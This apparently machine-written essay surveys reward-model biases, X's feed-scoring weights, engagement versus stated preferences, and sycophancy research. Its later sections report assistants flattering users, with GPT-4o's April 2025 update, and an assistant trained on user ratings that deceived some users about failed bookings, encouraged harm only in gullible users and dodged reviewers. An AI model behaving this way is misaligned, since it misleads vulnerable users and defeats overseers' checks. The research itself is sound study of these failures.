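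Related biases appear when reward models score complete answers. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested a recent open reward model by holding the answer fixed and changing only the person described in the prompt. The model systematically scored the answer higher when that person was white or male.

But a word's score can be a poor guide to the score of a text that contains it. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared answers in standard American English with equivalents in African American English. Every reward model it tested favoured standard English on some tasks and African American English on others. But when tokens were scored one at a time, those found only in African American English scored higher than those found only in standard English, across all the models. Someone who ran only the word-level test would have concluded that the models favoured African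 American English.

### Agency and communion

The contrast between "freedom" and "love" was systematic. Psychologists use "agency" for concerns with a person's own goals, such as success and ability, and "communion" for concerns with relationships, such as family and friendship. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) took a dictionary of words that experts had sorted into these two dimensions and scored each word as an answer to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

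On the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative questions, the pattern reversed. The effect size was 0.40 to 0.43. Both families still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers. The Llama-based models' top ten contained on average 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models' top ten contained five communion words and no agency words.

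The same split was already present in the language models, before any reward training. Llama gave agency words relatively more probability as answers, and Gemma gave more to communion words. Christian and colleagues also rearranged the formula for the result of RLHF, which gives

r(y) = λ × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a constant

Any two language models define an implicit reward, the score that would have turned one into the other in training. Here Gemma was the starting model and Llama the final one, and each word's score was weighted by its average probability under the two, so that junk words neither would ever produce did not dominate the result. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

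Differences in how developers trained the published reward models could still explain these results, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model. They used the same comparisons and settings for both and saved a copy every 1,000 steps. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two families was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four copies, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In runs on a second dataset, they used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons. More data shrank the gap, but the two families came close together only with roughly 100,000 comparisons.

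That figure applies to one pair of dimensions and two base models. Reward models built on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and training on 106,000 comparisons did not close their gap with Llama-based models. Two published reward models still differed markedly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developer had used a method that preserves the base model's ability to write text, and it may also have preserved the base model's leaning.

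Studies of language models themselves also find that preference data has less influence than earlier training. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used a psychological model of polite speech and found that the base model and its pretraining data had more persistent effects than the feedback dataset or the training method. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that a model's values are largely set slightly later, during supervised fine-tuning, when it learns to imitate example answers, and that preference training afterwards rarely changes them.

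If a developer builds an assistant and its reward model from the same base model, the assistant could therefore pick up that model's leaning twice, once through the score and once through the KL penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting point. The user who has quarrelled with her friend might then get advice that favours standing up for herself or making peace, even though no rater asked for either. It is still unknown whether a difference in one-word answers is large enough to affect advice in this way.

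### Following a stated user's values

A reward model's leaning would matter less if a developer could tell the model what a particular user values and have it score replies accordingly. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works, using 288 invented users. Each had one of 18 sets of values, taken from real answers to the World Values Survey, and one of 16 combinations of style preferences (long or short, easy or hard to read, confident or hesitant, warm or cold). GPT-4o wrote replies that differed in values, style or both, which produced 165,888 comparisons. The study gave these to two trained reward models and four general language models acting as judges.

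| What the system received | Share of correct choices |
|---|---|
| No information about the user | 42% |
| The full profile, about 200 statements on values and 4 on style | about 75% |
| Only the statements relevant to the question | over 99% |

The first two rows describe the best performer. The result in the last row is partly due to selection, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under that condition. It still shows that the replies contained enough information to identify the right choice, so the drop to 75% suggests that the systems had trouble picking out the few facts that mattered.

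In some comparisons, one reply matched the user's values but was in a style she disliked, and the other was in her preferred style but matched her values less well. When not told which should count for more, all six systems followed style more often than values, by 33 percentage points on average and by 47 in one of the trained reward models. The preference for style persisted when the profile contained four statements about values and four about style, so the number of value statements was not the cause. A user who values honesty and likes a warm tone could expect such a system to favour a warm, misleading reply over a cold, accurate one.

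Invented users hold their preferences more consistently than real ones, and the questions concern survey topics such as religion and immigration rather than everyday matters such as a quarrel with a friend. Some of the "wrong" replies were only more neutral than the right ones. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real use with 2,830 pairs of replies based on actual people's question histories. In each pair, one reply met criteria specific to that person and the other avoided them. The best accuracy in any subject area was 75.94%. This is similar to Ghate and colleagues' figure only by coincidence, because the models in this main test never saw the user's history. They beat chance partly because one person's criteria overlap with what most people want, and perhaps also because human checkers rated the rejected replies somewhat less helpful in general, at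 about 4.4 out of 5 against 4.9 for the preferred ones.

Reward models trained specifically for personalised answers have not solved the problem either. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), the scores from such models had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, although trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another.

Studies also disagree about whose values the scores reflect by default. Without a profile, the systems in Ghate and colleagues' study favoured secular replies and replies that put self-expression above security. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven other reward models with US opinion surveys and found the closest match with people from the American South and people with less formal education. The order of best-matched groups was similar across the seven models, with a rank correlation of 0.67. The two studies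 used different models, and Elle had them score multiple-choice survey answers, while Ghate and colleagues had them score full replies. Either difference could account for the conflicting results.

### Complete answers and private models

Style also carries too much weight in ordinary answers with no user profile. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature, such as jargon or vagueness, and asked three people to judge each pair. Four reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on jargon and on vagueness, but only about 15% of the time on list formatting. The raters behind the reward models' training data had only slightly favoured jargon, choosing the reply with it 54% of the time when just one reply contained it. Across all the features, the presence of a feature had a correlation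 of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices on the same pairs.

Correcting a bias in a reward model can create the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. An older model favoured long answers. The developers of several newer models had curated the data to remove that preference, and these models penalised length so much that they ranked some short wrong answers above long correct ones. On a wider set of questions, all five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with an admission of uncertainty. Removing a single direction from a model's internal activity reduced the biases about length and uncertainty, but did not work for sycophancy.

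All the trained reward models in these studies are open, and those whose size is reported have at most 27 billion parameters. In early 2025 Christian and colleagues wrote that no major laboratory had released a reward model. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI has since released one, which Fein and colleagues included among their five. A large company's private reward model might show less of its base model's leaning, because the company can afford far more than 100,000 comparisons, or it might have a different leaning that no outsider has measured. The implicit-reward calculation is of limited help here. It requires the probabilities that both the finished assistant and its starting version give to each answer, and it recovers the combined effect of all the training in between, not the reward model's share.

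## How a feed turns behaviour into one number

X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its For You feed and revised that code repeatedly during 2026. Outsiders can therefore read much of the formula behind the feed, which they can't do with the private reward models of the large AI companies.

### From candidates to a score

When the user opens X on the evening after the quarrel, the program gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts she follows and some from strangers. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the code that X released in August 2026, traces what happens next. A model estimates about sixty quantities for every candidate. Most are probabilities that she will take a particular action, such as liking the post, replying to it or reporting it. A few are amounts, such as the number of seconds she will spend on it. The program multiplies each estimate by a fixed weight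 and adds up the results:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + … + w(report) × P(report)

Unwelcome actions have negative weights. After the sum is calculated, posts from strangers keep 75% of their score, and the second post by any one author keeps 62.5%. A later step favours variety over near-duplicates. Fifty posts remain, and 35 of them reach her feed.

*X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the main positive weights in the August code. Copying a post's link is worth about 20 points. A reply, a quote or a share by direct message is worth 5, a new follow 4, a repost 1 and a like 0.5.

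These weights multiply the predicted probability that a viewer will take each action, not counts of what other people have done. After the release, a claim spread that one report, weighted at −234, cancels 468 likes, which treats the weights as multiplying counts. If the model gives a viewer a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.05 points and the possible report subtracts 0.023. Rare actions need large weights to have much effect on the score.

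Suppose two posts by strangers reach the scoring stage. In one, a woman says she cut off her best friend and has never been happier. In the other, a man says he realised he was partly to blame for a quarrel and apologised. The table applies the August weights to invented probabilities for four of the sixty predictions.

| Predicted action | Weight | "I cut her off" | "I apologised" |
|---|---|---|---|
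| Like | 0.5 | 6%, adding 0.030 | 20%, adding 0.100 |
| Reply | 5 | 8%, adding 0.400 | 1%, adding 0.050 |
| Share by direct message | 5 | 1%, adding 0.050 | 2%, adding 0.100 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.5%, subtracting 0.216 | 0.1%, subtracting 0.043 |
| Score | | 0.264 | 0.207 |

The first post ranks higher, almost entirely because she is more likely to reply to it. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, X had raised the weight of a like to 0.708 and changed the weight of "not interested" to −55.72 by early December. If only those two weights change, and the user and the predictions about her stay the same, the first post scores 0.214 and the post about apologising scores 0.236, so the post about apologising now ranks higher.

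Somebody at the company chooses these numbers, and the choice can greatly affect what users see. In 2021 Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in *The Washington Post*, citing leaked internal documents, that in 2017 Facebook had started counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. The company cut the angry face's weight in stages and set it to zero in 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before.

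People who write posts also respond to the weights. Asking for replies can bring them in even when the post interests no one. This is the kind of Goodhart effect that comes from other people exploiting a score. X now labels posts that push people to reply, share or click, and its description of the labels allows for removing the points those actions would earn. Mick believes this rule is already in force but could not confirm it, because one of the switches is not in the public code.

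### What accurate predictions leave out

Even if every probability in the table is correct, the 8% chance of a reply to the first post covers everything she might write, including "I needed to hear this" and "you will regret it". The author gets the same points for either reply.

The problem is worse with people she knows. When two users follow each other, the August code raises the weight on a reply to their original posts from 5 to 20. If the friend posts that evening and the model predicts that she will reply, the post climbs towards the top of her feed. This happens whether her reply is likely to be an apology or an insult, and X would count either as conversation.

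In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) measured how closely different actions match what people say they value. In September and October 2024, 715 US users of X installed a browser extension that collected their For You feed and the recent posts of accounts they followed. A language model labelled each post for 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition. The researchers compared these labels with each user's ranking of the values.

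People followed accounts that broadly shared their values (average rank correlation 0.30), but the values the algorithm tended to promote in those accounts' posts correlated at −0.15 with the users' own. The values it demoted included caring and dependability, though only slightly. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican correlation was slightly positive.

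The participants' own actions suggest a reason. They tended to like and repost content that matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but their replies showed almost no such correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Yet Twitter's 2023 code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, and the August 2026 code still used a ratio of ten. Epstein and colleagues suspect that people reply to posts they object to and are then shown more of them. They have not shown that this loop exists, and replies made up only 6.8% of the 961 actions they could analyse. If they are right, someone who argues with a cruel post because she cares about kindness may be shown more cruel posts, because the formula treats her objection as a reason to show them.

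Even a perfect forecast of behaviour depends on the ranking people saw when they made their choices. Lerman recounts the MusicLab experiment, in which people chose songs by unknown artists from a list ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that took an early lead became more visible and then got more downloads. Different songs became hits in otherwise identical settings, and a song's quality, measured separately, was a poor guide to its popularity. A model trained on those downloads could predict the next download very well while learning little about which songs people would have liked best.

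### Two selves and one record

A user's clicks can mislead systematically if she acts on impulse against her own reflective preferences. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this conflict as one between two selves. An impulsive self decides, item by item, whether to keep going, while a reflective self experiences the consequences and decides whether to use the platform at all. In the model, the platform tries to maximise the user's benefit but can observe only her engagement.

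A simplified version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Each time the user opens the feed, her reflective self values the first five posts at one point each. Later posts are worth nothing to her reflective self, and each takes up time worth half a point. After the fifth post, her impulsive self continues to another post with probability p each time, so she sees p / (1 − p) extra posts on average.

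| Pull of the next post (p) | Posts per session | Benefit to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 0.5 |
| 0.92 | 16.5, if she opens the app | −0.75 |

As p rises, she reads more and gets less out of it. Just above 0.91, a session leaves her worse off, and the reflective self stops opening the app. The platform's charts would show use climbing steadily and then falling to zero. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan call this going "cold turkey". In their model, it follows a stage in which users spend long sessions on a platform and gain very little.

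Longer sessions can also be good for the user. If p stays at 0.5 and the platform finds ten worthwhile posts for her instead of five, the average session grows from 6 posts to 11 and her benefit from 4.5 to 9.5. A product team that saw only the longer sessions could not tell which of the two changes it had made. The paper's general result is that some changes to a platform's mix of content raise both engagement and benefit, while others raise engagement but make users less happy.

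The simplified version assumes that the reflective self knows how a session will go. A user who expects to read six posts and reads sixteen may keep opening the app for months even though it leaves her worse off, so her loyalty would be weaker evidence that the app benefits her than the arithmetic suggests. The reflective self also may not always be the better judge. After a miserable day, an hour of silly videos may do her more good than she will admit the next morning.

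### An audit of Twitter's feed

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether this gap exists in a real feed. In February 2023, they asked Twitter users what they wanted and compared the answers with what the ranking gave them. They recruited 806 US adults from an online panel, all of whom used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

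A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each participant. It covered the screen while it worked so that nobody saw the tweets early. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all of the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they reported which emotions its author expressed, which emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan each one was, whether it expressed hostility towards the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

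People choose whom to follow, so an angry feed may reflect a user's choice of angry accounts. The chronological feed controls for this by showing the latest tweets from the same accounts. If the ranked feed is angrier, the user's choice of accounts can't explain the difference. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning more in the ranked feed.

| Outcome | Ranked feed minus chronological feed |
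|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by readers, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
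| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

By the usual rough standards, the effect on anger in political tweets is close to large, and most of the other effects are small. GPT-4 labelled the tweets' contents separately, with broadly similar results. The ranked feed made readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. This contradicted one of the predictions the researchers had registered in advance. They had expected the feed to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, because a company would want users to come back.

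The last two rows bear most directly on the gap between clicks and wishes. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the service. But users said they wanted its selection only slightly more than the chronological one. For political tweets they wanted it less, so their stated wishes conflicted with the time results mainly on politics.

The audit does not isolate engagement as the cause of every difference, because only the ranked feed could draw on accounts that participants did not follow. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the same data by account. In a politically balanced subset of 376 participants, Elon Musk, who had recently bought the company, appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked ones. Accounts that posted agitating material gained visibility in the ranked feed,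 and so did accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted. Once the researchers allowed for these and a few other differences between accounts, the apparent advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared. These are correlations, but they suggest that a feed can depart from its users' wishes for reasons other than engagement being a poor measure of those wishes.

The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and each rated only about twenty tweets, collected at one moment. People may feel worse about their political opponents just after reading a tweet without any lasting change in attitude. Trials that altered people's feeds for weeks or months and then measured their attitudes test whether such effects last.

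Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed built from what people said they wanted. They took each person's twenty or so tweets, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. The simulated feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the ranked feed, and more happiness.

But most of the improvement in partisanship and hostility came from the simulated feed showing people fewer tweets by political opponents and fewer attacks on their own side. People asked to choose had kept the hostility they agreed with, so attacks on opponents were about as common as before. Their feelings about each side were also much the same as under Twitter's ranking. An earlier study of Facebook found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. Favouring one's own side in politics may be more deliberate, in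 which case asking people to reflect will not remove it.

The small pool of tweets may partly explain the result. Twitter's algorithm had picked half of them, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. Milli and colleagues also tested a variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, which greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more tweets from their own side. That rule adds an aim beyond what each reader asked for, as do proposals to rerank feeds by the values that posts express.

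The same difficulty would arise for the user who had the quarrel. If she took a survey that evening about which posts she wanted, she might well choose the one about cutting off a friend. That stated preference, given in a few seconds while she was still angry, would be no closer to what she values than a click.

### The case for using clicks

Engagement data have the great advantage of being plentiful. Every scroll adds to the record, while few people answer surveys or press "show less". A model trained on so few responses predicts them poorly, and ranking a feed by a poor prediction of what someone wants can serve her worse than ranking it by a good prediction of what she will read.

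Survey answers also have biases. Economists have long preferred to study what people do, because what people say may not predict it and because people adjust their answers to what they think the questioner hopes to hear. A user might say in a survey that she wants foreign news and honest criticism, but find both boring. The audit gives some support to this defence of ranking by behaviour, because people reported a slight preference for the ranked feed across all tweets.

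Few critics of engagement ranking propose ignoring clicks. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already predict how users would answer questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and add the prediction to the ranking. The experts also agreed that this can make users more likely to stay with the service. X's "not interested" button similarly lets users state a preference deliberately, and the formula gives it a heavy weight. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback in the 2023 code because users could improve their feeds by taking a little time to indicate what they did not want, although clearer controls would be better.

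A platform funded by advertising still has a reason to give such answers little weight if using them shortens people's visits. In the two-selves example, lowering p from 0.9 to 0.5 would raise the user's benefit ninefold but more than halve the number of posts she reads and the number of advertisements between them.

### Chatbots trained to keep people talking

The same kind of data can train a chatbot. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine and colleagues studied Chai, an app for chatting with AI characters. They labelled past replies automatically by what users did next, such as whether they continued the conversation, instead of asking raters to compare replies. They then trained a reward model to predict those labels.

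The language model did not change. For each message, the model produced several possible replies, and the app used the reward model to reject the low-scoring ones. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised retention, the share of users who came back, by more than 30%.

People on a casual chat app may well want long conversations, so length could reflect real enjoyment. When people want advice, rewarding length can work against them. A reply that persuades a user to ring her friend ends the conversation, while a question about what else the friend has done wrong keeps it going for another half hour. A reward model trained on continued conversation would correctly predict that the question keeps the user talking, and would score it higher.

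In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it does not judge success by time spent or clicks and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also said it pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. OpenAI was describing how it judges its product and did not specify what its reward models score.

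If the two-selves model is right, return visits are a better measure than conversation length, because the user's reflective self decides whether to come back. But a return visit shows only that she expects some benefit, however small, and it doesn't show even that if she opens the assistant out of habit whenever she feels hurt. If she returns every evening for a week to talk about a quarrel with a friend, the advice may be helping her, or she may still not have rung the friend.

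## What models learn when approval is the target

The Chai app chooses replies by best-of-N sampling, in which a program generates N replies, scores each with a reward model and sends the one with the highest score. Raising N makes the selection stricter without changing anything else, so researchers often use this method to study what happens when a system optimizes harder for a flawed score.

### Choosing the best of many replies

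Suppose a model's possible replies about the quarrel would help the user by different amounts, which follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The reward model measures these benefits perfectly except for one reply in a thousand, which tells her, warmly and fluently, that the friend was entirely to blame. The reward model scores that reply above all the others, although it would leave her one point worse off than an average reply.

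| Replies sampled (N) | Chance that the sample includes the flattering reply | Average real benefit of the reply sent | Drift from the starting model (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.51 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.17 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.56 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | −1.00 | 8.21 |

The score of the chosen reply rises with each row. Real benefit also rises at first, because a bigger sample contains better replies. Beyond about a hundred replies, the benefit falls, because the misjudged reply is more likely to appear and is always chosen when it does. Someone who tested the reward model on a hundred random replies would have a 90% chance of finding no fault. The last column gives the drift from best-of-N sampling, using the standard formula log N − (N − 1)/N.

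Nobody can observe the real benefit of a reply directly, so experimenters need a substitute. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the 2022 study that set the pattern for this research, used a "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model judged pairs of replies, and "proxy" reward models learned from its judgements. The researchers then optimised against a proxy while tracking the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed the formula

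gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √KL

The constant α sets how fast the score improves at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The score peaks at d = α / (2β). Both constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size, so the researchers could predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size.

They found no equally clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that the average gain in real benefit cannot exceed

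σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of benefit among replies, K is the permitted drift, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all replies that suit a given request. The smaller of K and the logarithm sets the limit. A developer who allows more drift than the data can support gains nothing and risks going past the peak.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons, and 8,192 replies to each of 128 requests. The highest gold score they could reach grew in line with √log M, even when they added enough noise to flip a third of the judgements. This growth is very slow. If the gain were proportional to √log M, doubling the gain that 600 comparisons can support would take about 130 billion comparisons. A curve in log M fitted the smallest proxy's results almost as well, so the steeply diminishing returns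 are better established than the exact formula.

Both studies measure how far one reward model departs from another. If the gold model overrates flattery, as people sometimes do, its score could keep rising while users get worse advice. Aouad and colleagues leave testing with human preferences to future work.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A failure of this kind occurred in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

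OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company fine-tunes a model on example answers, then scores its replies with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's final behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

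The update passed several checks before release:

- Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy.
- Safety reviews concentrated on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes topics such as suicide.
- In a trial with a small number of users, the users seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy.

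The company acted on the users' approval despite the testers' doubts. User trials rely partly on thumbs-up rates, the same kind of click that training had just begun to reward, so they can confirm that training raised approval but cannot show when users are approving of bad advice.

The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early test phase and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, but none of these measures removed users' ratings from training.

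OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This diagnosis is credible because the company had access to the training records. But the update combined several changes, OpenAI called its assessment an early one, and it reported no experiment that isolated the effect of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### How far approval explains sycophancy

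Researchers often blame sycophancy on human raters who prefer agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation on three public collections of human choices. Because agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophantic, an AI grader first judged whether the user's claim was sound, then rated how far each reply agreed with the claim. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable reply minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

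| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors asking their own questions | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The pull towards agreement is weak overall, and ties were the most common result in all three collections. But in Chatbot Arena, people judged answers to their own questions and clearly favoured replies that backed them up when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter. People who click a thumbs-up button are in much the same position. The three collections also contain different conversations, so who was judging may not fully explain the difference.

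Inappropriate agreement can also have other causes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose grading criteria emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained on criteria that played down the same values. They had chosen those values because they expected them to increase inappropriate agreement; randomly chosen values sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it. Placing a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect without any further training, raising inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 finished models.

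In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. They ran three benchmarks on three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage. The first benchmark measures how often a model drops a correct answer when a user objects, the second how often it echoes a user's stated opinions, and the third how often it protects a user's self-image when giving advice. By the end of fine-tuning on example answers, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

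The biggest later increase came in a different stage, during training that rewards answers a program can check. One model's tendency to echo opinions rose from 82% to 94% in that stage, which is hard to explain by raters' vanity.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data is more to blame than users' preferences. Their evidence is strong for these three models, but it does not fully rule out approval as a cause. OpenAI writes that its example answers come from people or existing models, and those models may already have learned from approval. Also, none of the three models trained on live ratings from users, which the GPT-4o update added.

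Users reward flattery, wherever it comes from. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants who discussed a conflict with the flattering assistant trusted it more, rated its answers higher and were more inclined to use it again. A company that tracked ratings, trust and return visits would therefore see good results on all three from an assistant that also made people less willing to apologise. The researchers found that the flattering assistant mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to consider that person's point of view, which may explain the unwillingness.

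### Training on individual users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a developer repeatedly trains an assistant on users' ratings. A small assistant, Meta's Llama 3 8B, talked with users simulated by language models and received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained it on these ratings, then repeated the cycle with the updated assistant.

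The experiment had four settings. In one, users described a temptation such as drug use or theft and rewarded the assistant for encouraging it. In another, users asked for a travel booking, but could not see that the booking tool had failed. The other two covered political opinions and advice about trying something harmful for the first time. The assistant had already had safety training and behaved well at the start in almost every case. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use, reporting failed bookings as successful and agreeing with extreme political views.

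In those runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the temptation setting more realistic by having only some users reward it. The assistant saw a short description of each user, which implied that the person either was gullible and dependent on the chatbot or made independent decisions. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the trained assistant gave it to them and behaved properly with everyone else. The result also held when the descriptions differed in ways unrelated to gullibility.

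Such a small group can have this effect because an assistant that can tell the groups apart can gain extra approval from the 2% without losing the approval of the other 98%, as it would if it encouraged everybody. A KL penalty may not stop this, because the penalty averages over conversations and a change confined to 2% of them adds little to the average. In theory, the size of the vulnerable group makes no difference to what training aims for, because the formula for the result of RLHF applies to each request separately.

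The obvious remedies worked poorly. The researchers mixed in ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the total, but the harmful behaviour largely remained. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them, which is harder for a reviewer to recognise as a fault. For instance, it cast doubt on the weather at their destination.

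Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also missed much of the change. The trained assistants often scored about the same as the original, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, their scores did not differ. Adding safety data improved some scores, but the harmful behaviour continued. Benchmarks that average over ordinary questions seldom include the cue that triggers that behaviour.

Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected harm, and they concede that one of them, the advice setting, is unrealistic. No real person gave a rating in their study, so they cite one by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which training on approval led models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers were correct. Real users may well be easier to exploit than paid raters, because an assistant usually knows nothing about the rater but may know a good deal about the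 user. The profiles that increased inappropriate agreement in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests contain this kind of information.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Simulations cannot show how often real users hand their judgement to an assistant, or whether they like the result. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

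They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions go against those values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so they mainly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. Value judgement distortion potential arises when a user delegates moral judgements, or her understanding of what she values, to the assistant. In a mild case she occasionally asks for its opinion. In a moderate case she regularly treats it as the arbiter of right and wrong, perhaps asking whether she is a good person. In a severe case she relies on it systematically and puts its judgement above her own.

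The definition excludes much ordinary flattery. If the user calls her friend selfish and the assistant agrees, the case does not count because she had already made the judgement, but it does count if the assistant volunteers that the friend is "toxic". Overconfident claims about what the friend is thinking are classified as reality distortion instead.

A fast model first screened out conversations with little relevance, mostly technical ones, leaving about 110,000. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each from "none" to "severe". To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Claude's rating matched the human label exactly in 74% of cases and was within one level in 96%. The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks, because on a four-level scale a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level unless the human label was "severe".

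Anthropic's summary of the study gives approximate rates by severity:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
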